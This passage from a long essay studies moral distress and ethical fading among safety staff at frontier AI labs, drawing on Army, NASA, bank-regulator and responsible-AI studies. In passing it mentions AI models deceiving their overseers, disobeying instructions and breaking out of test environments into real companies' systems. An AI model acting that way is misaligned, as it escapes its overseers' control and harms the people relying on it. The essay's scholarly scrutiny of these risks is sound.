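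The next trial, reported in *A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning* (Litz, Yeterian and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 174 veterans to twelve sessions of either an enhanced version of the therapy or a supportive therapy. The enhanced version added letter writing, a meditation on kindness and more structured homework. In the supportive therapy, patients worked on current problems and did not discuss the trauma. Both groups improved. At the end of treatment, 57% of the assessed patients in the enhanced therapy had probably recovered their ability to function in work, family and social life, compared with 36% in the supportive therapy. The corresponding figures for recovery from PTSD were 15% and 3%.

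The average advantage across all patients was small, at 0.15 of a standard deviation for daily functioning and 0.39 for PTSD. It did not last through the follow-ups at three and six months. Fewer than half of the veterans completed the six-month assessment, so the trial provides only weak evidence about long-term effects.

The trials also selected patients by PTSD diagnosis, because no scale for the symptoms of moral injury existed when they began. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* points out that this could exclude people with moral injury who do not have PTSD. It could also make a treatment look less effective, because PTSD scales focus on fear and may miss improvements in shame or trust. This would be a serious gap for a safety researcher whose trouble was guilt about a report.

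Other treatments have similar limits. Williamson, Kothari and colleagues (2025) describe more than a dozen in *Moral injury prevention and intervention* and conclude that there is no gold standard. Trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy reduced PTSD, depression and shame among 74 veterans but did not change their quality of life. The reported results of Restore and Rebuild, a British program, were good but came from only 20 veterans. In another trial, 102 university students who had wronged someone spent six hours on a self-forgiveness workbook and condemned themselves less afterwards. Of the participants in these trials, the students have lives most like those of office workers. A researcher who had signed a misleading safety report would welcome a similar reduction in self-condemnation, but the report would still need to be corrected.

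### What changed in the psychiatric manual

In September 2025, the American Psychiatric Association expanded the category "Religious or Spiritual Problem" in its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem." The Human Flourishing Program (2025), the Harvard research group that worked on the proposal, reported the change. The association's *Updates to DSM-5-TR Criteria Text* lists changes for that month.

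The program announced the change under a headline that could mislead, that the DSM "recognizes moral injury," because the manual still has no disorder of that name. *Defining Moral Injury* explains that the category has a supplementary code, Z65.8, for problems that may affect a patient's condition without being a diagnosis. The manual describes moral problems as experiences that "disrupt one's understanding of right and wrong" or a person's "sense of goodness of oneself, others or institutions." These problems can include moral dilemmas and moral distress as well as moral injury.

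A clinician could therefore record that a safety researcher had lost faith in her employer's goodness without calling her ill. This matters because she might be right about her employer, and a code in her file would not change the organization.

### From wards and war zones to AI developers

Safety staff at frontier AI developers chose their employer and could usually find another well-paid job quickly, even if they lose shares and access to models by leaving. A soldier who leaves without permission commits a crime, and a nurse can change hospitals but may find the same shortages at the next one.

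Surveys of nurses have found that the intention to leave has more to do with problems in the institution than with individual cases. Of the nursing findings, this is the most likely to apply to safety researchers, because the mechanism does not depend on illness or low pay. By inference, a researcher who loses the same argument about testing time at every launch would be more likely to think of leaving than one who reads a single disturbing transcript. However, the nursing surveys were small.

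Among safety researchers too, more people probably experience potentially injurious events than develop moral injuries. If half of a safety team said that they had acted against their values, the studies of veterans and health workers would suggest that most of them were not injured. The share who were injured might well be smaller than in those groups, because safety staff rarely see anyone hurt.

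Broken promises about safety are also a plausible equivalent of betrayal, though they may do less harm to people who can leave. The suicide figures come from people who had been to war or who worked in emergencies and hospitals. They should not be applied at all to AI researchers, for whom no comparable data exist. Even the civilians in the review by Williamson and colleagues mostly worked close to violence or death: police officers who had killed or seriously injured someone, journalists who covered a terrorist attack, teachers in violent parts of El Salvador, and veterinarians.

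The treatment results have little direct application to safety researchers, because the patients had PTSD and most had been to war. Still, the therapists accepted that guilt may be justified, and this approach could help a counselor at a lab, who might otherwise try to talk a researcher out of an accurate judgment.

When people can leave a job easily, their departures also distort any survey of those who remain. Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff in January, 30 of whom are badly distressed, and 20 of those 30 resign during the year. If nobody replaces them and nothing else changes, a survey in December will find 10 distressed people among 80, or 12.5%. The lab's leaders might see the fall from 30% and conclude that morale had improved greatly, although nobody had become less distressed while working there.

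To avoid this mistake, researchers would need to ask staff the same questions when they join, at regular intervals and after they leave, and to record who leaves. Former employees could rate their distress on a scale without revealing anything confidential about a model. In a team of fifteen, however, a manager could easily guess who gave which answers, so someone outside the company would have to hold the data.

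## Field and interview studies in armies, banks, spaceflight and technology companies

Questionnaires can measure a nurse's distress, but to learn how her hospital came to accept the practice that causes it, researchers have to ask people how they do their work or reconstruct past decisions from documents. For *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015), both retired officers on the staff of the Army War College, asked people in the US Army about their work. They used the theory of ethical fading to explain why officers who pride themselves on their honesty sign untrue reports.

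### False reports in the US Army

The Army required more training than its units had time for. In a 2002 study, Wong counted 297 days of mandatory training for company commanders, who had only 256 days available for it. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general examined 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all the mandatory training and paperwork during the cycle that prepares units to deploy. Because commanders could rarely report that requirements were unfinished, many falsely reported that they had completed them.

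Wong and Gerras discussed false reporting with "scores" of officers and some civilians. They spoke to captains at two bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers at the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many discussions began with firm denials that anyone filed false reports, but hints to the contrary usually emerged after about 20 minutes. Once officers conceded that it happened, they gave examples freely.

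In a squad of nine soldiers, the smartest would take an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. One unit in a combat zone met its quarterly sexual assault training requirement by gathering the platoons around a radio and telling them not to touch girls. In a more serious case, after a bomb injured two lieutenants, a captain falsified how far one person had stood from the blast because an accurate report might have forced an evacuation that left soldiers without a leader. American officers also rated the readiness of partner forces lower at the start of their own deployments and higher near the end.

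The Pentagon staff who received such reports knew they were unreliable, and one admitted filing some in an earlier post. Wong and Gerras call this a "mutually agreed deception."

*Lying to Ourselves*, a 2015 study of US Army officers, argues that the ethical side of false reporting fades partly because of euphemisms. Officers spoke of "checking the box," "fudging" and giving headquarters "what they want," and some described lying to the system as prioritizing or accepting prudent risk. Officers also sign so many statements that a signature no longer feels like a promise. An officer who would hate to lie to a commander's face can more easily tick a box on a form that goes to a distant headquarters.

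Officers who still had doubts justified their false reports, most commonly by saying that the requirement was stupid. They also said that the mission mattered more, or that the false report protected soldiers. Wong and Gerras suspect that the real motive is often ambition. One officer pointed out that a commander who truthfully reports 85% looks like the only one in the Army who failed.

These discussions are good evidence that officers file false reports, since the officers had little to gain by admitting it. They are much weaker evidence of how common the practice is, because Wong and Gerras do not explain how they chose the officers or how many they spoke to. At least some of the discussions took place in groups, where one person's confession can encourage others to confess or exaggerate.

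The discussions also cannot establish that anyone's ethical concerns had faded. The early denials could equally mean that officers no longer thought of these reports as lies or that they knew they were lying and were reluctant to tell two researchers from the War College. The justifications suggest that many did know. The captain who falsified the blast report had weighed the lie against soldiers' lives, which is closer to moral disengagement than to fading.

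Overload is a plausible cause of inaccurate reporting, but Wong and Gerras had no lightly burdened unit for comparison. The problem also predates online courses. In 1970, a War College study found inaccurate reporting throughout the Army and quoted a captain who blamed the impossible demands of higher officers.

Wong and Gerras recommend that senior officers talk openly about their own compromises, and that a central authority add up all the requirements and cut them to fit the time available. They say the Army should ask for an officer's word only on important matters and check minor ones by sampling or audit. They also say leaders should accept some honest reports of 85% compliance. They do not test any of these remedies.

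Wong and Gerras's arithmetic applies to AI developers more readily than their psychology does. If a safety framework requires 30 days of testing and the launch schedule allows 20, staff will have to skip some of the testing. Their safety report will be accurate only if they can write "not done" without being punished. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, which is the kind of report Wong and Gerras want to encourage.

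### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Unlike army officers who sign false reports, the people responsible for the space shuttle's booster rockets mostly followed the rules before Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing seven astronauts. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the conclusion of many observers that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. She had started with a similar suspicion but changed her mind after years of studying NASA's records and interviewing participants.

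Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the shuttle's booster segments against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. When erosion returned in 1984, they treated it as acceptable because it was less than 0.095 inches, and a ring missing that much had still sealed in tests. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found soot that had blown past a primary ring. That April, gas eroded a primary ring in a nozzle joint by 0.171 inches and damaged the backup ring behind it. NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight that followed.

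Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers see something the design did not predict, investigate it, find an explanation and formally accept the risk. The accepted risk then becomes the standard for judging the next surprise. The release limit in the earlier example rose from 20% to 35% in much the same way. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, argued that it made no sense to calculate a safety factor from the erosion of the rings. They were not supposed to erode at all, so he saw the erosion as a sign that something was wrong.

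On the evening before the Challenger launch, freezing temperatures were forecast. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence. The link to cold looked weak because gas had also blown past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers conferred in private and reversed the recommendation.

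The participants had compared only the flights with damaged rings. The commission later included the flights without damage. Rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. The engineers might have won the argument with these figures, which everyone at the meeting could have obtained.

Six months before the Challenger accident, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint could kill people. Normalization of deviance therefore describes what an organization officially accepts better than what its members notice. It can happen among conscientious people who discuss safety every week.

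Vaughan studied a single case whose outcome she already knew. Engineers in every complex project accept surprises that turn out to be harmless, but few people write about them. Applying her concept fairly would require saying in advance which accepted anomalies are dangerous. But NASA did lose a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after coming to treat strikes by falling foam as routine, and it then reformed how it handled dissent.

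By inference, safety staff at a frontier developer should be wary of the argument that a behavior is acceptable because the last model did it too. If a model deceives its overseers in a way that nobody predicted, and the company releases it without incident, the release shows only that the behavior did no visible harm once, and does not explain why it happened. The burden of proof also matters. On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers found themselves having to prove that the launch was unsafe, when reviews normally required them to show that it was safe.

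### Bank examiners in New York

Some bank examiners are employed by a regulator but work at the bank they examine and depend on its staff for information. Embedded evaluators at AI developers are in a similar position. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out why the New York Fed's supervisors had not acted on the risks.

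Beim's confidential 2009 report drew on interviews with New York Fed employees. They described a culture that was too deferential to the banks and where people were afraid to contradict their superiors. Some waited to learn what the boss thought before giving an opinion. Others had stopped objecting after a few rejections. Decisions needed so much consensus that strong findings became weak. One employee had seen examiners begin to adopt the bank's point of view within weeks. Beim recommended hiring examiners who would speak up, even if some proved disruptive, and rewarding those who disagreed.

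These interviews show two different problems. An examiner who stays quiet because her last three objections failed still knows what she thinks, and her silence resembles the later stage of moral distress. Another may have come to share the bank's view of its own risks and see nothing to object to. Encouraging people to speak up would help the first examiner much more than the second. The interviews cannot show that bolder examiners would have prevented the crisis, and they took place after it, when employees had reason to blame the culture.

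Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed as an examiner in late 2011 and helped supervise Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. Segarra said that her superiors had pressed her to change her finding that Goldman had no firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy that met the Fed's guidance, and that they fired her because she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her for her performance. Goldman said that it did have a policy. Her supervisor held that Goldman's policies might have gaps, but that it was wrong to say it had none.

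Segarra had secretly recorded some 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published excerpts. Critics said the recordings showed timid supervisors who worried about being too forceful with Goldman. Dudley defended the New York Fed's supervision before a Senate committee that November. A federal judge had already dismissed Segarra's lawsuit, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2015. The central legal issue was whether the law that protects bank whistleblowers covers breaches of supervisory guidance, so the courts never decided whose account of her firing was right.

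An outsider cannot tell from these events alone whether the New York Fed fired the examiner for refusing to soften a correct finding, or for overstating a finding and refusing to correct it. Even a regulator that welcomes dissent might fire someone for the second reason. To distinguish the two explanations, an outsider would need to know how the New York Fed treated other examiners who disagreed, and how it treated equally difficult employees who did not.

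### AI ethics workers before the frontier frameworks

The closest published studies of technology staff are about people who work on responsible AI, a field concerned with fairness, privacy, transparency and other social effects of AI products. The findings of two of the most detailed studies date from 2023 or earlier, before frontier developers began to publish safety frameworks.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies. Colleagues were usually friendly to these workers and agreed that ethics mattered, but difficulties arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and few executives would delay somebody else's product over an ethical problem. Companies also judged staff by measures such as revenue and monthly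 users. One intern had to show that a harm would cost the company more than preventing it would, and never saw strong enough evidence of this.

Ethics workers had little formal power and depended on personal relationships, which could break each time a company reorganized. Companies reorganized often, and one intern had three bosses in three months. The ethics work was also not very visible. Only one of the six product managers who answered a separate inquiry had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

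As a result, workers who raised concerns bore the risk themselves. One worker, called Dave in the study, had started the AI ethics program at an earlier employer. He left because he expected to discover a problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle without any protection. Another, Sam, considered it risky to be loud about slowing things down. Several participants thought that women and members of ethnic minorities were under the most pressure, because they were more likely to feel obliged to speak and to suffer for it.

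Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample may leave out the people with the most to tell. It may also leave out contented staff who saw no reason to take part. The study records what participants feared more than what happened to them, and it does not count the people who lost a promotion or a job after objecting.

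*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies, conducted between February and July 2023. At some companies, ethics reviews had become a normal part of releasing a product, and senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question selective data. Even so, ethics staff had much more influence over measuring problems than over fixing them. Before a major release, one scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines was told, "You have 3 months before we ship," and the findings would not change the schedule.

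Some participants did not want the final say. They saw their role as supplying information, and one thought product managers should decide, since a model also has to be useful and affordable.

To get anything done, ethics staff presented ethical problems as legal risks, product defects or threats to the company's reputation. A single lawyer who said the law required a change could overrule any number of unhappy executives. A participant in the earlier study by Ali and colleagues rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and instead offered to help them make a better product.

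This is the reverse of ethical fading, since these people saw the ethical issues clearly and chose to frame them in business terms because that worked. But if a problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, one manager saw "virtually no way" to get the work done. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result a minimum viable ethics, after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest product a company can release.

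Some participants sincerely believed that ethical AI and a good product were the same thing. They may have been right in many cases, such as when a chatbot invents facts. Others may have repeated a useful argument until they believed it, but a single interview cannot show whether a person's beliefs have changed. A frontier lab could check its own records for this. If safety staff justify every delay by the damage an incident would do to the company, someone should ask what they would recommend if the damage fell only on outsiders.

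### Newer interviews

Responsible-AI work has become more professional since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. Before 2022, practitioners often had not heard of the tools researchers had built for them. Participants in more recent studies use and adapt these tools, and more companies have internal policies and review boards.

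The low priority given to responsible-AI work has been harder to fix. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often put this work behind other AI development. That figure counts papers that mention the complaint, and many of them may have studied the same few large firms, so it does not show that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 papers, and only two papers reported controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them inside knowledge of the industry and also an interest in how it is perceived.

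The clearest recent accounts of pressure on testers come from China. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people who work in or close to red teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses before others do. Testing often began only after developers had built the product, when serious flaws would be expensive to fix. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later. In another project, testers found they could access a weather-prediction system's controls and pause its sensors. Leaders at first enjoyed the made-up disaster reports the testers generated and thought of using them for publicity. When the testers continued, the leaders became furious and ordered them to stop.

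These testers had noticed the problem, and so had their bosses. An engineer at an online retailer said even more directly that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst offender. This is open calculation, so ethical fading is the wrong explanation for it.

Another tester's remark in the same study is more relevant to a well-meaning lab. The tester said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less inventive, even if nobody pressures them. Ren and colleagues interviewed people in one country. More than half had done this work for less than a year, and only some were employed by technology companies. Their accounts show that such pressure exists, but not how much of it there is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

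*Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral thesis on AI bias (Malone-Gawu, 2025), reports "ethical fatigue" among practitioners, the strain of caring about ethics where others treat it as a low priority. Repeated defeats over ethical concerns may produce this strain. One participant was tired of raising fairness in meetings that always ended with performance targets and deadlines. Another described becoming the conscience in the room, "and that gets heavy."

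The description closely matches moral distress. It also fits Epstein and Hamric's crescendo model, but the thesis cannot test that model because it doesn't measure distress or follow anyone over time. The study is mainly about where bias comes from, and this finding is supplementary. The thesis also uses "ethical fatigue" in a second sense, for what happens when responsibility is spread among so many people that nobody holds it. The sample is tiny, and its exact size is unclear because the thesis usually reports nine participants but lists ten and once mentions eleven. The term is a useful label for something practitioners recognize, but there is no evidence yet on how many experience it or whether they leave because of it.

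*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) applies ethical fading directly to AI companies. "Ethics suppression" is Frimpong's term for ethical oversight that exists on paper but has little effect on decisions because of deadlines, weak authority or scattered responsibility. It differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show. The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents and reports. These can show that a review board lost power or that researchers left, but not what employees noticed or stopped noticing, so the link to fading remains a hypothesis.

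*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers, including frontier company staff, about AI systems that could take over AI research. All the participants from frontier companies reported regular internal discussions of how such systems might improve themselves. One was impressed that the company's leaders knew about the worries, raised them unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics were more likely to have given the matter little thought.

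Frontier participants reported that leaders discuss danger with employees, which differs sharply from the New York Fed that Beim described, where employees waited to hear the boss's opinion. But the same participants also described an environment built for rapid progress, with huge commercial incentives. The discussions they reported were about danger in general, which is easier for a leader to talk about than a particular employee's objection to a specific launch.

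### From these settings to frontier labs

In all four settings, people had reason to think that reporting bad news would hurt them more than staying silent. An Army commander who reports 85% stands out among colleagues who report 100%. Thiokol's engineers had to defend their warning to a customer who wanted to launch. Examiners in New York learned to wait for their superiors, and AI ethics workers worried about their careers. According to the studies, most of the trouble arose because people with doubts generally had less power over the decision than people with a deadline, a budget or a client to satisfy.

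Gradual change in a standard is much less common in this evidence. Vaughan documented it in detail at NASA, and Wong and Gerras describe officers growing used to false reports, but the interviews with technology staff are mostly about people who lost arguments, most of whom knew they were losing. Ethical fading may be rarer than its theorists believe, or it may be hard to detect in interviews, since participants cannot describe a problem they never noticed. Researchers also tend to choose organizations in which something has already gone wrong. They have not compared these with similar organizations under similar pressure whose staff reported bad news and were heard.

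Responsible-AI staff and frontier safety researchers do different jobs, although some people have done both. Responsible-AI staff work mainly on harms that AI products already cause, such as hiring tools that disadvantage women. Many work at large companies whose leaders never claimed that the company existed for ethical reasons. Safety researchers at frontier labs worry more about catastrophes that have not happened. Their employers have published thresholds that staff can cite, and some of their leaders say they share the researchers' fear.

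These differences should make it easier for safety researchers to object, so the finding about personal risk may apply less to them. They could also make it harder to recognize when an objection has been brushed aside. An ethics worker has little doubt about why she lost if her manager has never heard of her team. If the executive who overrules a safety researcher shares her fears and explains that the launch serves the same goal, she has much more reason to wonder whether she was wrong, and sometimes she will have been.

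## How safety staff explain joining and staying

A few safety researchers have explained publicly, under their own names, why they work at a frontier lab, and critics have replied at length. These explanations show which reasons a person was willing to give at the time. They are weaker evidence of why the person joined or stayed, since nobody is aware of all their own motives.

### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

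The most detailed of these accounts is *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, eventually leading a team that studied how advanced AI might change the world. Anthropic hired him to help write the document that describes the character and conduct it wants from its model Claude. He thought this might be the best way for him to help, but he was not confident and saw the job partly as a way to find out.

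Carlsmith raises an objection to the job itself. If AI destroys humanity, the most likely cause may be a model that disobeys its instructions, and better instructions would not help with that. He gives this argument some weight, but he thinks a model could also cause a catastrophe by obeying badly chosen instructions, as King Midas suffered when he got exactly what he asked for.

He then considers whether Anthropic does more harm than good by speeding up the race. He tentatively concludes that it does more good, because a frontier company can do things outsiders cannot, such as sharing credible evidence of danger from its own models. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. In the footnotes he admits that this comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would do instead, and that he distrusts any argument that relies on the company accepting crippling commercial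 costs. He also thinks one person's work can do good inside an organization that does harm, so the answer does not settle whether he should join.

Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He knows of no developer with an adequate plan for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He writes that in a wiser world, no company would be allowed to build it yet. The only viable justification he sees for trying is that someone else would build it anyway, and he notes that people can misuse this argument when they merely want to be involved.

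Carlsmith also expects the job to affect his thinking. A company can become an echo chamber, and people are "quite epistemically permeable," absorbing the beliefs of those around them. He had published his main views before joining, and he plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company and to arrange his finances so he can afford to leave. But he declines to promise that his views will not move toward his colleagues', because they may teach him something true. This is reasonable, but if he agrees with them more in a few years, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether he learned from them or only got used to their views.

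Readers on the forum LessWrong pressed Carlsmith about money. One asked why someone who helps shape Claude's character would accept equity, when a judgment that further training was unsafe could cost him a fortune. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and that he would accept it "for now." He wanted to be able to donate the money, but he also valued the freedom and security it would give him and his family. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said they hardly ever noticed their equity when arguing for steps that would cost the company money. They thought colleagues' opinions, a stable high-status job and the feeling of being in the know were much stronger influences.

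Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that sways them. Research on bounded ethicality supports this point, and the employee conceded that outsiders had little reason to take the original claim on trust. But if the employee is right about social pressure, giving up equity would remove only a small part of the bias. Pledging the shares to charity might remove even less, since a higher share price would still mean more money for causes the donor cares about.

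On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter thought Carlsmith had written a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic and was "tying himself in knots" to take the job. Another replied that Carlsmith probably just weighed the same objections differently. Carlsmith's post doesn't show which of them is right, because someone facing a close decision would list serious objections, and so might someone who finds it easier to admit objections than to act on them.

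### The case that labs bend judgment

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic should be expected to do harm. In Ellen's view, engineers make models more complex and connect them to more of the world faster than anyone can invent general ways to contain them. Methods for inspecting and controlling a model also make it easier to sell, and a finding about a dangerous ability can give colleagues ideas for building it. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to product work, and a visible safety team helps the company recruit idealists and reassure politicians.

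Ellen also thinks that people lose perspective when they work long hours among colleagues paid by the same employer. Ellen's evidence for this is thin: a lab researcher volunteered to read Ellen's long outline of the control problem and never got back to it. Ellen believes the researcher was too busy to think about fundamental questions, but there may have been other reasons.

80,000 Hours, a careers organization that lists jobs at these labs, disagreed. Its representative told Ellen that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers, although the organization's own guidance urges great care before joining a company that might do enormous harm. The usual argument for taking such a job is that a careful person in it is better than a careless one. A commenter added that beliefs within an organization tend to converge, so every employee who argues persuasively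 that AI could kill everyone shifts the whole company's views a little.

Ellen replied that this reasoning covers only one vacancy at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups all stopped recommending lab jobs, the labs would lose a helpful endorsement, and a whole community would see that something was wrong. But a researcher deciding alone cannot assume that others will join her. The commenter's argument also has a weakness, because if beliefs in an organization converge, the newcomer's beliefs will move too, and she is one person among thousands.

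Critics of the labs commonly argue that safety researchers can persuade themselves to stay even when they are acting in good faith. A researcher who asks whether the world is better off with her at the lab has to compare it with a world she will never observe. She can therefore defend almost any answer, and staying brings money, status and interesting work. Being intelligent may not protect her, since it also helps her find better arguments for what she already wants. People who reach the opposite conclusion tend to leave or never join, which partly explains why her colleagues agree with her.

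These critics often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which then helped turn language models into popular commercial chatbots and so intensified the race. Ellen goes further in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), arguing that researchers now at Anthropic sped up AI so much, by scaling up OpenAI's GPT models and then founding a competitor, that nothing else they did could make up for it. Ellen states that this is not a balanced analysis.

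The argument from incentives is a good reason to give less weight to insiders' agreement that it is right to stay, but it does not show that they are wrong. Their incentives would lead them to that view whether or not it is correct. Critics also have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which no one can observe, and some of them gain readers and standing by opposing the labs. The history is ambiguous too, because human feedback also made models more likely to follow instructions and to refuse some harmful requests. Whether its development did more harm than good depends on what would have happened without it.

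### Can an openly stated danger become routine?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation prompted two of Anthropic's safety leads, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, to describe the danger publicly while staying in their jobs. According to Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to."

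Marks said that developers can nudge models toward better behavior but have nothing that robustly aligns them. The plan, "insofar as there is a plan," is to make AI systems better at aligning their successors than people are at aligning today's models. Marks stays in the hope of making extinction less likely. The Next Web interpreted Coxon's departure and Hubinger's reply as opposite answers to the argument for keeping a careful developer at the front. The writer Cal Newport said in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the replies shocked him more than the resignation.

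These statements count against a simple version of ethical fading, because Hubinger and Marks describe the stakes without the euphemisms that the theory predicts. Axios notes that some critics dismiss such warnings as hype meant to raise valuations and attract regulation that favors the leading companies. Hype might explain why staff call their technology powerful, but it explains less well why the head of alignment science would announce, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, that it has no plan for the hardest part of the problem.

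Researchers who speak openly about the risk of extinction can still undergo ethical fading, because it happens in particular decisions. A researcher could sincerely tell the public that AI might kill everyone and, the same afternoon, treat a request for two more days of testing as a scheduling problem. Repeating an estimate of the risk might also weaken its effect. If everyone on a team can quote a probability of catastrophe, quoting one takes no courage and may no longer lead to discussion of what to do about it.

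Carlsmith describes something similar from before he joined a lab. At a dinner with Open Philanthropy's global health staff, he noticed how heavily a decision that children's lives depended on weighed on them. His own work concerned far larger risks, but they were so abstract that he found it easy to lose emotional contact with the stakes. The subject itself can therefore create emotional distance, whoever the employer is. A lack of visible emotion is also weak evidence of carelessness, since a surgeon can be calm and still take great care.

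A team could check whether its risk estimate still affects its decisions by asking what it would do differently if the risk were 1 percent instead of 10. At the higher number, it might run extra tests or oppose a certain kind of release. If nobody can name a difference, staff may be repeating the number out of habit. Outsiders cannot run this check from a post on X, and they may not even see what staff really think. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers sound more moderate in the press than in private.

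### Four tests for telling drift from a change of mind

Joining a lab or staying at one does not prove that a person is rationalizing. Someone who shares all of Ellen's fears could still reasonably think that their own work will reduce the danger, and a person can also rationalize a decision that happens to be right. The writers are self-selected. People who joined for the money, or who have stopped thinking about the question, have little reason to publish an essay about it, and others may stay silent because they fear trouble at work. These accounts therefore show what some thoughtful people argue, but not how common their reasoning is among safety staff.

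Four questions can help distinguish drift from an honest change of mind. Suppose a researcher writes, when she joins, that she will leave if her lab releases a model before completing its tests for biological weapons risk. Two years later the lab does so, and she stays.

One way to judge a researcher's reason for staying is to ask whether she would have accepted it when she joined. She would probably have accepted that outside evaluators had already completed equivalent tests, but probably not that she now leads a team and would miss it. Outsiders need a record of her earlier views to make this comparison. Carlsmith's post is a good record for judging his future views, because he set out his opinions of the risk, the company and regulation before he started work. It is less useful for judging his decision to join, since he had already made that decision and had shown the text to Anthropic's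 communications staff. The posts by Hubinger and Marks record their views at one date, and cannot show on their own whether either would have accepted the same reasons for staying when they joined.

The test also applies to companies. In a footnote, Carlsmith discusses evidence that early investors believed Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier of AI abilities, though it now pushes that frontier. He distinguishes a broken promise from a sincere reluctance that later gave way. Judging whether the reluctance gave way for good reasons requires knowing what Anthropic's leaders would have accepted as a good reason at the time.

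**Did evidence or circumstances change?** Outsiders can answer this most easily because much of the evidence is public. Between Carlsmith's post and Hubinger's, models became more capable, and some broke out of test environments into the systems of real companies. Carlsmith saw no adequate plan for superintelligence in 2025, and Hubinger still saw none at Anthropic ten months later. A researcher who worried about the missing plan in 2025 and felt calmer by the end of 2026 would need to cite some other improvement, though she may know of one that she cannot disclose. It would be a warning sign if she took good results as proof that her work succeeds, bad results as proof that the lab needs her, and both as reasons to stay.

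Many people without that stake agree about the size of the danger. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, or 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is close to the second figure, though it covers only the next decade. Many of the researchers surveyed also earn their living from AI, so they have some stake too.

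Outsiders who agree about the danger still disagree about whether anyone should work at a lab, as the exchange between Ellen and 80,000 Hours shows. The comment accusing Carlsmith of tying himself in knots had received 16 votes of disagreement and 3 of agreement when its author counted. But another reader suggested that people could be rejecting the accusation of bad faith rather than the criticism of his decision, and some voters may have friends or job prospects at the labs. Better judges would be experts who own no shares in the labs, don't want to work at one, haven't built a reputation on opposing them, and have access to the confidential evidence.

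**Did the person write down a condition for leaving and keep to it?** Carlsmith wrote that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from doing roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wanted. Readers can only partly check this condition, because they can count his essays but only he knows how many he wanted to write. He also hopes that he would admit his error and leave if he concluded that the job was a mistake. This intention appears sincere, but it offers little protection against drift, because a person whose judgment has drifted may never conclude that the job was a mistake.

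Others set a date for deciding whether to stay. In *Career Update*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini announced that he would join Anthropic for a year and had not decided what to do afterwards. A deadline makes people choose again instead of staying by default. But it does not specify what should make them leave, so Carlini could stay longer without breaking any commitment.

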